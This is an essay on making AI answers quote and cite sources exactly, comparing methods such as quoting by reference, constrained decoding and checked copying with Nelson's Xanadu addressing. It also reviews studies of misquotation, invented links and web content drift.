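A cited paraphrase corresponds to a content link, with the model's sentence at one end and a passage at the other. Nelson's links also had a type, such as "comment", which most AI citations lack. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to supply one. After each sentence of an answer, the model lists the source sentences that support it, each with a document number, a sentence number and a label: quotation, compression (a summary of one or more sentences) or inference. The label shows readers how to check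 the claim. They can check a quotation by comparing characters, but for an inference they have to follow an argument.

Wei and colleagues define "quotation" more loosely than Nelson does, because they include close paraphrase. They could count "prior Xanadu source code" as a quotation of Nelson, but the extra word makes it a different text, which in his design needs a content link.

The team compared its model with 14 others on 4,838 questions with source documents. A link counted as correct only if the document, the sentence and the label all matched the reference. The score, F1, combines the share of a model's links that were correct with the share of the reference links that it found. GPT-5 followed the required format in 99.85% of its answers but scored only 17.9 out of 100 for its links. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.9, and the team's model, a specially trained version of the small Qwen3-8B,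 scored 51.2. When the researchers checked only whether the team's model had named the right documents, it scored 92.4. Models did best on quotation and much worse on inference.

The low scores partly reflect the strict marking, since two careful people could disagree about whether a sentence is a close paraphrase or a compression. Newer models may also do better. Still, the gap between 92.4 and 51.2 suggests that a model can often find the right document without identifying the right sentence and how it relates to the answer. A citation to only a whole page would hide this failure.

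### An address for every part of a page

*SPIRE* starts from the other end and tries to preserve the address of each passage from the moment the page arrives. The software keeps the HTML tree and gives every part of it a path, a list of numbers that leads from the top of the tree to that part, counting from zero. The paper's small example is a page whose body contains one section, with the heading "Title" and two paragraphs:

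| Path | Part of the page |
|---|---|
| [0,0] | The section |
| [0,0,0] | The heading |
| [0,0,1] | The first paragraph |
| [0,0,1,0] | The text "First paragraph." |
| [0,0,2] | The second paragraph |
| [0,0,2,0] | The text "Second paragraph." |

The path [0,0,1,0] goes from the whole page to its first part (the body), then to the body's first part (the section), the section's second part (the first paragraph), and the text inside that paragraph.

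A selection is a document D together with a set of paths P, so, like a content list, it consists of pointers. To show the selection to a model or a reader, the software applies

Subdoc(D, P) = Prune(D, Up(D, P) ∪ Down(D, P)).

Up adds every part of the page that contains a selected part, and Down adds everything inside a selected part. Prune then deletes the rest of the page. For example, selecting the heading text and the text of the second paragraph produces a smaller valid page that keeps those two pieces in their original order and drops the first paragraph. The Up step is essential because if the set contained the first paragraph but not the section around it, pruning would stop at the body and lose the paragraph.

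A valid fragment can still be hard to understand, so a further step adds paths for the page title, the headings that apply to it, and the labels of lists and tables. For example, if a list has the item "Lunch" with "Sandwich" and "Salad" under it, selecting "Sandwich" brings in "Lunch" but not "Salad". The software stores the original selection separately and adds the context only when it displays or indexes the text. It can therefore always distinguish the passage it found from the context it added, whereas chunking loses that distinction.

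In the last stage, a language model chooses the evidence. The software expands each search result with nearby text, wraps every citable unit in a numbered label, and prompts the model to pick the labels needed to answer the question. If the question is who described the Analytical Engine, the model should return the label for "Her notes described the Analytical Engine", which the software converts back to paths. The model doesn't have to reproduce the sentence, so it can't misquote it.

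Rainey and colleagues tested the method on 400 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several documents, and 400 ASQA questions, which are ambiguous and need longer answers. Each method could return about 1,000 tokens of evidence per question, and a second language model judged whether each citation helped answer the question.

| Method | HotpotQA: helpful citations | ASQA: helpful citations |
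|---|---|---|
| Baseline that retrieves blocks of HTML | 336 of 1,514 (22.2%) | 998 of 1,658 (60.2%) |
| Sentences with paths, no added context | 836 of 6,077 (13.8%) | 767 of 1,872 (41.0%) |
| Sentences with paths and added context | 479 of 2,225 (21.5%) | 1,236 of 2,010 (61.5%) |
| The same, plus a model that selects evidence | 538 of 822 (65.5%) | 1,673 of 2,058 (81.3%) |

The added context raises the helpful share by about half on both sets. Addressing single sentences fits more useful citations into the same space than the baseline, at about the same quality. But the biggest improvement comes from using a model to select evidence, a step the researchers did not give the baseline. Having a model choose among labeled chunks of flat text might have improved the results nearly as much. The experiment evaluates only the evidence, so it doesn't show whether a finished answer would cite the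 passages correctly.

The paper credits Nelson's *Literary Machines* with the ideas of reusing text by reference and addressing parts of documents, but objects that transclusion does not specify how much surrounding structure a fragment needs to make sense alone. The criticism is fair for a machine reader, because a language model can use only what the software puts in its input, whereas Nelson expected a person to open the original next to the quotation.

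Nelson's permanent addresses have another advantage over paths, which only record a position in the page. If someone inserts a paragraph under the heading of the small page, "First paragraph." moves to [0,0,2,0], and its old path leads to the new paragraph. Project Xanadu's 1972 links had the same weakness. Paths are reliable as long as the software works with one fixed copy of a page, so a system that shows them to readers must also keep that copy.

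## Getting the source's exact words into the answer

In *SPIRE*, the language model picked evidence by label and ordinary software copied the text. In most chatbots, the model writes out the quotation itself, and many systems never check it against the source. Developers have three better options: the model can name a passage for software to insert, software can restrict the model's quotations to strings that occur in the source, or a program can check each quotation after the model writes it.

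### How often models misquote

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, measured misquotation in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Working in 14 languages, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers. In the 1,053 that contained direct quotations, they checked whether the words matched the cited source and came from the person named, and found significant problems in 12%. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least often.

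Some of the quotations were reworded. The BBC quoted Sharon Graham, who leads the British trade union Unite, as saying that members couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000. Perplexity quoted her as saying they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", and linked to the BBC article containing her real words. The same answer quoted a statement by Birmingham City Council that the evaluators couldn't find anywhere. ChatGPT quoted the phrase "balanced and fair" correctly but credited it to Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, instead of his economy minister.

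The 12% is a share of answers, so we can't tell from it what fraction of individual quotations were wrong. The journalists were also judging answers about their own employers' work, and they decided for themselves what counted as significant. The assistants tested are now old, and newer ones may well misquote less. In a smaller BBC study six months earlier, 51% of answers had a significant problem of any kind, compared with 37% of the BBC's answers in the later study. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

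Models often make mistakes when copying text, even when it is in their input. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, pieces of code, and random strings that imitate encryption keys. An answer counted only if every character was right. Three small open models succeeded 52% of the time on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, succeeded 56% of the time on the contracts.

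One model changed a capital P to a lowercase p in the middle of a key but copied the characters around it correctly. Another stopped copying a laboratory procedure after the first sentence, and others continued past the end of the passage. Careless copying explains only part of the low scores, because the models also had to find the right clause and put it in the required format. After training on examples of the same tasks, the three small models averaged 91%.

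### Quoting by reference

Yeung, who worked at Invetech, a company that designs medical devices, described a way around the problem in April 2024. A doctor can't use an assistant that quotes a guideline correctly most of the time. The solution that Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, proposed is that quoted text should never pass through the language model at all:

1. A program splits the documents into chunks about a paragraph long and gives each one a unique reference string.
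2. The program puts the best-matching chunks into the model's input with their strings, and the prompt tells the model to attach the right string to whatever it quotes.
3. The model writes an answer with quotations in it. Software keeps the reference strings and throws away the quoted words.
4. The software looks up each string in the index and inserts the stored text in a blue box. If the string isn't in the index, the model has invented it, and the software rejects the quotation.

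The words in the blue box always match the stored text, but the model can still choose an irrelevant chunk or write incorrect commentary around the box. Yeung compared the method with an ordinary RAG system on 60 questions. With the method, 2% of answers had invented content outside the box, compared with 12% for the ordinary system, and 92% had a relevant quotation, compared with 90%. Those differences amount to about six answers and one answer, and the questions aren't public, so the test shows little more than that the method did no obvious harm.

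The hardest part of the design may be the reference strings. Yeung notes that two documents can have the same name, that many documents contain a "Section 1: Introduction", and that a collection may hold several revisions of one text. Nelson's permanent addresses were meant for these cases. A company can build similar addresses for its own files, but they work only within its own index.

Anthropic added a similar feature to Claude in January 2025. In the example from its documentation, *Citations*, a developer sends a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and asks what color the grass and sky are. Software splits the document into sentences. When the model cites one, it writes a short marker in a standard format, and the software converts the marker into a document number, a start position, an end position and the text between them. The first citation covers positions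 0 to 20, which contain "The grass is green." and the space after it. The second covers positions 20 to 36. Counting from zero, as Anthropic does, Nelson would have written each span as a start and a length: (0, 20) and (20, 16).

The quoted text is in a separate field from the answer, where Claude wrote "the grass is green" without a capital letter or a full stop. The citation is therefore a content link between Claude's phrase and a sentence in the document. The reader gets something like a transclusion only if the developer's interface also displays the cited text. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, tried the feature on one of his own blog posts and built a small tool to display the cited text as block quotations. One citation in his output covers 243 characters, including the curly apostrophe and long dash of the original.

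Since software takes the cited text from the document, the model can't misspell it or cite a passage that doesn't exist. Anthropic doesn't bill the quoted words as output, which fits this account of where they come from. But the feature doesn't ensure much beyond that:

- Claude may leave a claim without a citation. Anthropic tells developers who extract data to check each field, because the service doesn't guarantee one, and warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none.
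- The positions refer to the text that the developer sent. With a PDF, software extracts the text first and the citation gives only page numbers, so a digit that the extraction garbled would reappear, faithfully copied, in the quotation.
- The document number, like OpenAI's source IDs, means nothing outside the one request.
- The cited sentence may not support the claim.

Anthropic (2025) reported in its launch announcement that the feature found up to 15% more of the relevant passages than most developers' own systems. It also quoted a customer, the financial software company Endex, as saying that its problems with invented sources and formatting had fallen from 10% to zero. The improvement is plausible, but both figures come from an advertisement.

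### Answers made only of quotations

VerbatimRAG, an open-source system, goes further by showing the reader only the parts of the retrieved chunks that answer the question, without any commentary from the model. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied it to more than 114,000 papers on computational linguistics. They first converted each PDF to plain text, and the converter replaced some formulas with placeholders, so the passages are verbatim copies of the converted text but not always of the original paper.

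The team's best extractor is a small model with 150 million parameters. It reads the question and a chunk, then labels each token of the chunk as evidence or not, without writing any text. Software then joins the labeled tokens into spans, drops any shorter than ten characters, and merges spans at most 20 characters apart. The output is a list of positions in the source, much like a content list.

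To test it, the researchers took 20 invented search queries and the five best chunks for each, and marked the passages they considered most relevant. In 53 of the 100 pairs, the chunk contained nothing relevant. They scored each extractor by F1, as Wei and colleagues did, but counted matching words instead of links. The small model scored 53.6 out of 100, and the best large language model, GLM-5, scored 48.7. The small model did better mainly because it more often returned nothing. It did so for 60 of the chunks, compared with only 35 for one version of the language model Mistral Small.

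With 20 queries, a gap of five points could be luck. The more interesting result is that every system had low agreement with the annotators, partly because the right answer is often unclear. For one query about parsing, a method of analyzing sentence structure, the annotators marked 92 characters of a 4,700-character chunk, or 2%, but 76% of another chunk. They were not experts on that topic, and Recski and colleagues did not measure how often two annotators agreed.

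Amar, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks*, measured this on a wider range of texts that included emails, hotel reviews and medical abstracts. Two students followed 105 instructions to select passages. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect, about the same as their agreement with language models (0.61). A program can check whether a quotation is exact, but there may be several good passages to quote. An extractor that scores low against one person's choices may have picked a bad passage or a different good one.

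### Constrained decoding

Under constrained decoding, the model still writes the quotation itself, but software removes every option that would depart from the source. Let S be the source text, w the part of the quotation written so far, and P(v) the model's probability for the next token v. Let A(w) be the set of tokens v for which w followed by v occurs somewhere in S. The software replaces P with

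P′(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summing over all u in A(w), if v is in A(w), and P′(v) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model is quoting Nelson's clause about the code release and has written "prior Xanadu". It gives the next word "source" a probability of 0.6, "code" 0.3 and "software" 0.1. If "prior Xanadu" occurs in the article only before "code", the software sets the other two probabilities to zero and raises that of "code" to 1. At the start of the quotation, though, almost any word in the article is possible.

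To find the permitted tokens quickly, the software can store the source strings in a trie, a tree in which every path from the root spells out the beginning of a string. *GRAFT* (2026), a system for searching scientific literature, uses a trie to make a model write only valid paper identifiers. The software forces the model to stop when an identifier is complete, but a quotation can end after any word of the source, so the software has to leave the stopping point to the model.

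Many developers already use constrained decoding to make models produce valid data formats. The decoding software follows a grammar, a set of rules about what may follow what. According to *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), a grammar fixed in advance can enforce the format but cannot require the output to repeat the input. These grammars usually describe context-free languages, and the set of all strings that consist of some text followed by an exact copy of it is a standard example of a language that is not context-free. The software therefore has to compare the output with the source at each step. The paper's method compares them byte by byte, because a token may include a space or comma that lies outside the passage.

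A constraint makes the quoted words exact, but it can't ensure that the model quotes the right passage. Suppose the model writes that a drug works in humans, then starts to quote the source sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure in mice" as evidence. After "blood pressure in", the software allows only "mice", so the reader gets an exact quotation that doesn't support the claim.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of controlling copying, including their own method, CopyGen. The table shows how often the three small models reproduced a passage exactly. The "simple constraint" allows only continuations found in the source.

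| Kind of text | Ordinary generation | Simple constraint | CopyGen | Ordinary generation after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13.7% | 0.0% | 23.6% | 95.0% |
| Scientific articles | 62.3% | 62.5% | 86.4% | 90.6% |
| Code | 76.9% | 89.4% | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| Random strings | 54.5% | 54.5% | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Average | 51.9% | 51.6% | 70.3% | 91.3% |

The simple constraint did not help on average because it could not determine where a passage should start and stop. It failed completely on contracts, where the model had to put each clause in a structured data format, presumably because line breaks and quotation marks in that format require extra characters that aren't in the contract.

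CopyGen starts when the last few tokens of the output match a run of text in the source. A small added network proposes how many tokens to copy, and the software checks each one in turn by calculating a margin, which is the model's score for that token minus its score for the best alternative. Zhang and colleagues found that correct copying usually has a large margin and that mistakes cluster where the margin is close to zero. They trained a second small network to raise or lower the margin in these doubtful cases, and the software keeps the copied text up to the first token whose margin is not positive. Copying also makes the models about 15 times faster, because they can output a long passage in one step. CopyGen still decides case by case whether to copy, so it makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out.

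All of these methods need access to the model's probabilities while it writes. As Amar and colleagues point out, developers who use someone else's model over the internet usually don't have that access. They can still check the quotation afterwards.

### Checking a quotation after the model has written it

In checked copying, the model generates the quotation itself, and a program then searches the stored source for it. The strictest matching rule requires the quotation to occur in the source character for character. This rejects many accurate quotations, because the stored text may contain line breaks, curly quotation marks or double spaces that the model writes differently. The program can normalize both texts first, for instance by turning every run of spaces and line breaks into one space and every curly quotation mark into a straight one.

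Writers also leave words out and mark the gap with an ellipsis. To check such a quotation, the program splits it at each ellipsis and searches the source for each part. The parts must all appear in the same order without overlapping, and the gaps between them should not exceed some limit, such as the length of a paragraph.

Suppose that the stored copy of Nelson's article has a line break after the word "Xanadu" in the clause "until the open source release of prior Xanadu code in August 1999":

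| What the model writes | Result |
|---|---|
| "open source release of prior Xanadu" | Exact match |
| "prior Xanadu code" | No exact match, because the source has a line break where the model has a space; matches after normalizing |
| "the open source release … in August 1999" | Matches under the ellipsis rule; both parts occur in order, with four words left out |
| "prior Xanadu source code" | No match under any of the rules |

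Each relaxation of the rule lets some errors through. If the program normalizes by deleting all punctuation, "$1.5 million" and "$15 million" become the same text. The ellipsis rule is riskier. If a source reads "The release was not, as some had hoped, a working system", "The release was … a working system" passes the test and reverses the meaning. An interface can reduce the danger by letting the reader expand the ellipsis to see the missing words.

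Finding a match also gives the passage's location, which restores some of what the model lost by retyping it. The software can store the starting position and length, discard the model's copy and display the source, as in quoting by reference. The connection is weaker than in Xanadu, where two texts count as the same only if they share addresses. A short phrase such as "in August 1999" may occur several times in an article, and the match doesn't show which occurrence the model was copying. The matching text may also be a quotation from somebody else, in which case the program credits the article that contains it instead of the original author.

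Some systems accept near misses and correct them. When Amar and colleagues find no exact match, they search for the source passage that the fewest word changes would turn into the model's version. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, compare the sets of words in the two texts. If A and B are those sets, the similarity is the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both:

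J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the similarity reaches 0.7, the software replaces the model's quotation with the source passage. "Prior Xanadu source code" and Nelson's "prior Xanadu code" share three of their four distinct words, which gives 0.75, so the software would restore Nelson's wording. Perplexity's version of Sharon Graham's sentence scores only about 0.3, so the software would not accept it as a quotation.

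Comparing word sets ignores order, and one small word has little effect on the score. "The release was open source" and "The release was not open source" score 0.83. After the replacement, the reader sees the source's exact words, but the model's claim may still depend on its incorrect version. A careful system would therefore show that it had corrected the quotation or have the model reconsider the claim.

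### The right document and the wrong passage

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared several of these methods in a framework they call FullCite. They told two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, to follow each claim with a document identifier and a verbatim passage from that document. In one condition, they relied on the prompt alone. In another, they used constrained decoding for both the format and the quoted words. In a third, they checked and corrected the quotations afterwards with the 0.7 threshold.

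The questions came from ASQA, BioASQ (a biomedical collection) and ExpertQA, which covers 32 fields. The table gives Qwen3-8B's F1 scores out of 100, first for citing the right documents and then for quoting the right passages.

| Method | ASQA: document / passage | BioASQ: document / passage | ExpertQA: document / passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
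| Constrained decoding | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
| Checked copying | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |

The document score is higher than the passage score in every case, and the same was true of Gemma. Wei and colleagues' much stronger models showed a similar gap. Both stricter methods helped Qwen find better passages, but checked copying did better than constrained decoding with both models on all three sets of questions. This is possibly because text that a model writes freely can still identify the intended passage when a few words are wrong, while a constrained model that starts copying the wrong passage has to continue with it.

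The stricter methods also often failed to produce an answer. If the output broke the rules, the software made the model start again, up to three times, then reported that it couldn't answer from the documents. On ASQA, around 40% of attempts ended this way. That may sometimes be the right response, since some of the documents contained no explicit evidence. The models also cited earlier documents more often. In BioASQ, where each question comes with five documents, 81.8% of the citations were to the first two.

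The passage scores probably make the models look worse than they are. For ASQA and ExpertQA, another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, selected the reference passages, and the researchers then reviewed and refined them. A different passage that proves the same point would score badly. Both models are also small and had no special training in citation. But the experiment shows that a system can quote the correct document exactly and still choose the wrong passage.

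### An AI answer as a content list

Nelson's format could record which words of an answer come from a source and which the model wrote. Suppose that an assistant gives this answer to a question about Xanadu's source code:

Project Xanadu kept its central idea secret "until the open source release of prior Xanadu code in August 1999". The release gave programmers a working system.

Let Nelson's clause occupy addresses 20001 to 20065 in a store of permanent text, and let the model's own words receive new addresses from 50001 onwards. The answer then has three entries:

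| Span | Origin | Words |
|---|---|---|
| (50001, 45) | The model | Project Xanadu kept its central idea secret " |
| (20001, 65) | Nelson's 1999 article | until the open source release of prior Xanadu code in August 1999 |
| (50046, 49) | The model | ". The release gave programmers a working system. |

The model writes the quotation marks, but the words between them come from the source. Software can therefore enforce a rule that quotation marks in an answer may enclose only a span that points to a source. If the model had typed "prior Xanadu source code" between quotation marks itself, the words would have had addresses in the 50000s, and the software could have removed the marks or rejected the answer. The same rule would have caught the statement that Perplexity invented and attributed to the city council.

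Several other checks need no language model. If someone still keeps a copy, a program can fetch the 65 characters from the store and confirm that the answer displays them unchanged. It can calculate that 65 of the answer's 159 characters, or 41%, are Nelson's. It can open his article at address 20001 and show the rest of the sentence. If other answers are public and use the same format, it can list every one that quotes the clause.

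The model's first sentence paraphrases the rest of Nelson's sentence, so it needs a content link to those words, perhaps of the type Wei and colleagues call "compression". Software can check that both ends of the link exist and show them together, but someone still has to decide whether the paraphrase is fair.

The last sentence has no link. Software can flag it as unsourced, but it would also flag a true sentence that the model failed to cite. To find out that the claim is misleading, a reader would have to look beyond Nelson's article, for example to Don Hopkins's complaint about the code.

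## Addresses that still lead to the quoted words

A content list that points to address 20001 is useful only while somebody stores the text there. A citation in an AI answer usually depends on a web address, which is weaker because the page's owner can edit, move or delete the page at any time. Readers notice link rot, in which the address stops working, because the browser shows an error. They can easily miss content drift, in which the address still opens a page but the text on it has changed. If they do notice that an accurate quotation is missing from the page, they may wrongly conclude that the AI invented it.

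### How often web pages vanish or change

Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. Many lost pages survive as copies. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up Pew's 5.4 million addresses in the Wayback Machine, the archive's public store of saved web pages. About a quarter of the addresses were dead, but only one in ten was both dead and missing from the store. Another 18% still worked but had no saved copy, so their text may disappear for good if the owners take the pages down.

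Three Harvard researchers measured both kinds of failure in links from New York Times articles and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review as *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*. They found that 25% of the links to specific pages no longer opened, with a rate of 6% for links from 2018 and 72% for links from 1998. Reviewers also checked 4,500 links that still opened and found that 13% no longer led to the information the article had referred to, with a rate of 4% for links from 2019 and 25% for links from 2009. One article from 2008 linked to the page of a New York City council member, and the same address now leads to the page of whoever holds the seat.

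Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) report a much higher figure in *Scholarly Context Adrift*. They compared saved copies of web pages that scientific articles had cited with the live pages, and found that over 75% had drifted. Their software scored the similarity of the whole text, so an edit unrelated to the citation could count as drift, whereas the reviewers of the Times links checked whether the relevant information was still there. Neither team checked whether a particular sentence survived word for word. The rate of drift for quotations probably lies between the two results.

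### The links that AI assistants supply

An AI answer can also contain an address that the model invented. In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers gave each tool a passage from each of 200 articles, ten per publisher, and asked where it came from, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025). More than half of the citations from Gemini and Grok 3 led to invented or broken addresses. TechStory reported 154 out of 200 for Grok 3. The tools also often linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the publisher's own page.

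Four research papers from 2026 give a better picture of newer systems and of what happens to their links over time.

| Who checked | Links they checked | Links that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Ten models from 2024 and 2025 | 5.4% to 18.5%, depending on the model |
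| Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified* | Eleven leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Up to 5.9% |
| Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* | Search results cited in real chats with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek | 0.5% to 3.6%, with another 8% to 10% unclear |
| Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* | Sources that AI systems cited in 2023, revisited in October 2026 | 11.8% dead, or 16.0% including pages whose content had gone |

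The percentages are not directly comparable, because Amani and colleagues counted a link as failed only if the server returned a "page not found" error, while Rao and colleagues also counted timeouts and most other errors. But Onweller and colleagues counted even paywalls and blocked visits as failures, and still found only one bad link among the 2,159 that GPT-5.4 gave. So the newer models do seem to supply better links than the older ones.

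It is harder to establish that a model invented an address. Rao and colleagues looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine. If the archive had a copy, they called the link stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. If it had none, they called the link hallucinated. Under this rule, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the ten models' links were hallucinated. The researchers describe that as a cautious lower bound, but the Internet Archive's own numbers suggest that the rule can overcount. In Pew's sample, 26% of pages were dead, and the archive had copies of dead pages equal to only 16% of the sample. The rule would therefore have labeled more than a third of the dead pages hallucinated, although all of them had once existed.

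The same problem probably explains an odd result in the real chats. Amani and colleagues applied nearly the same rule and labeled as hallucinated up to 2.0% of the links that the chatbot had taken from its search results. Search engines seldom return pages that never existed, so many of those links probably led to real pages that nobody had saved. But four of OpenAI's older search models gave Rao and colleagues about 110 dead links, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Chance is very unlikely to explain that, so the models almost certainly made up most of those addresses.

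Software can catch many dead links before a reader sees them. Rao and colleagues wrote an 83-line checker and let three models use it to test and replace their own citations. By the main count, the share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't fully match a breakdown of the final answers, which still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as invented. The checker also could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked it or had a paywall. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged.

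Checking whether a page opens cannot detect content drift. Zhang (not the Zhang behind CopyGen) therefore had a language model judge whether each page still supported the claim for which an AI system had cited it in 2023. When the program accepted every page the server returned with a success code, 21.9% of the pages that once supported their claims no longer seemed to do so. Most of these apparent changes arose because the program had received a robot check, a substitute page, or an empty frame that fills with text only when a browser runs the page's scripts. After Zhang set those aside, 57 of 981 claims, or 5.8%, had lost their support.

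That rate, after about three years, falls between the rates for the newer and older Times links. It covers only the pages Zhang could check (40.5% of the total) and depends on a language model's judgment. A program that relied on the success code would have reported drift nearly four times as often as it happened.

Some of Gemini's links have an additional weak point because they pass through a redirect service, an intermediate address that forwards the reader to the real page. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) covers 396,188 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity gave between June and September 2026, including about 7,000 Gemini sources linked this way. Some of these redirects had expired when the researchers tried to follow them, so they could recover only the website's name from the link's title, not the page. Google Cloud's documentation mentions redirect addresses for image sources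 but gives no lifetime for them, so it is unclear whether Google sets a fixed expiry date. Resolving each redirect as soon as the answer arrives would at least preserve the page's own address.

### One edit and nine kinds of address

A web address identifies a page, but a quotation needs an address for a passage. Several methods exist, and an invented example shows how they differ. A city archive has a web page with a heading and one sentence, which an AI assistant quotes. A week later the staff add a paragraph above the sentence and change "March" to "April". The table gives each piece of text's path in SPIRE's format and its position, counting characters from 1 and each line break as one character.

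| Version | Text | Characters | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | City Archive | 1 to 12 | [0,0,0] |
| Old | The reading room opens in March. | 14 to 45 | [0,0,1] |
| New | City Archive | 1 to 12 | [0,0,0] |
| New | Visitors can now park behind the building. | 14 to 55 | [0,0,1] |
| New | The reading room opens in April. | 57 to 88 | [0,0,2] |

Someone now follows the assistant's citation, which the system made from the old page:

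| Kind of address | What the reader gets after the edit | Does it reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Web address alone | The new page | No |
| Web address and span (14, 32) | "Visitors can now park behind the" | No, though the text is plainly wrong |
| Web address and path [0,0,1] | "Visitors can now park behind the building." | No |
| Web address and the paragraph's name | "The reading room opens in April." | No |
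| Web address and the quoted words | No exact match | Yes, if the software reports the failure |
| Link to the old revision | The old page | Yes, if the site lets readers compare revisions |
| Archived copy from before the edit | The old page | Yes, by comparison with the live page |
| DOI | The version that the publisher now offers | Only if the publisher marks versions |
| Hash of the old page | Nothing, unless someone stores a copy under the hash | Yes, but not which words changed |

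Character positions fail because the new paragraph shifts everything after it. The Little Transquoter, a Project Xanadu program, used such positions on the ordinary Web. It took a list of web addresses, each with a starting character and a length, and assembled the passages into one page with links to each source. This follows Nelson's content list, but his design also needs text that never changes. The Web doesn't provide that, so after the archive's edit, a page built this way would contain half a sentence about parking.

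Paths fail here as they do on SPIRE's small page, because the quoted paragraph moves to [0,0,2]. This failure is worse in one respect, since the old path leads to a complete, sensible sentence that a reader might accept as the source. Page structure also changes quickly. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Adar and others in which the median survival rate of page elements was 98% after a day, 63% after five weeks and 11% after a year.

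If the page's author has given the paragraph a name and keeps it there, linking to that name works better. The link still reaches the text even if the paragraph moves, but it shows the current wording, so the reader finds "April" and can't tell that the assistant had quoted the page correctly.

Searching for the quoted words is the only method in the table that can both find the right place on the live page and reveal the edit. Browsers support a simple form of this called a text fragment. The link includes a phrase, and the browser scrolls to that phrase and highlights it. If the link includes the whole sentence, the browser finds no match and opens the page at the top. If it includes only "The reading room opens", the browser highlights those words and the reader doesn't learn about the change.

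The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the Web, has a fuller annotation format that records the exact words and a little of the text before and after them. Software can use this record to search for an approximate match. The old and new sentences share five of their seven distinct words, a similarity of 0.71, which just passes the 0.7 threshold that Yeginbergen and colleagues used. Their system would then replace the quotation with the source's new wording. That is sensible when a model has miscopied a source, but here it would turn an accurate quotation into one the assistant never made. The software should show "March" and "April" together so the reader can see the difference.

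A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent name for a document, usually a journal article. When the article moves, the publisher updates the web address the DOI leads to, so a DOI protects well against link rot. It doesn't identify a passage, and it distinguishes versions only if the publisher gives each one its own DOI.

A hash, by contrast, gives no location. The old page's hash would stop matching even if the staff had only added the paragraph about parking, so a careful system would hash the quoted sentence separately. It could then hash each sentence on the new page, and the lack of a match would show that the quoted sentence itself had changed.

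### Saving the page at the moment of citation

The revision link and the archived copy both preserve the quoted words, but revision links work only on websites that keep their own history, as wikis do. For other pages, readers need an archived copy. The Memento protocol lets software search many web archives at once for copies of a page and the date each was saved. Jones and colleagues used it to search 19 archives.

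An archived copy of a page may differ from the version that was cited. Jones and colleagues describe a paper, published on August 15, 2009, that cites the homepage of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory. The Internet Archive has copies of that homepage from May 8 and August 27, but they look completely different, so they don't show which version the paper's author saw. The researchers counted an archived copy as reliable only if the closest copies before and after publication matched. About 30% of more than a million references met that standard.

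Authors can avoid the uncertainty by saving the page when they cite it. Perma.cc, a service from the Harvard Law School Library, does this for legal writers, whose citations then include a link to the saved copy. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) describes Robust Links, an approach that also keeps the ordinary link and adds machine-readable notes, so that a reader can open either the live page or the saved one.

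A search assistant can save a copy of the page it quotes more easily than a human author can, because its software has just downloaded the page. It could store the text, the date, the web address and a hash, and give the quotation's position in the stored text. In the example, the span (14, 32) would always lead to "The reading room opens in March." because the stored copy doesn't change. Positions and paths are the simplest and most exact addresses on a stored copy, although they are the two least reliable on a live page.

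Silvello points out that a model using a database often cites a query and its result, and that other people keep updating the database. The citation should therefore identify the version of the database as well as the query, so that someone can rerun the query and get the same rows.

### Gwern's objection and Nelson's answer

Storing a copy for every citation may seem to concede the main practical criticism of Nelson's design, which Gwern made after trying something similar. For a commentary on the short story "Suzanne Delage", he marked each passage of the story with a name and linked to the names, because ranges of characters in the file kept moving as he edited.

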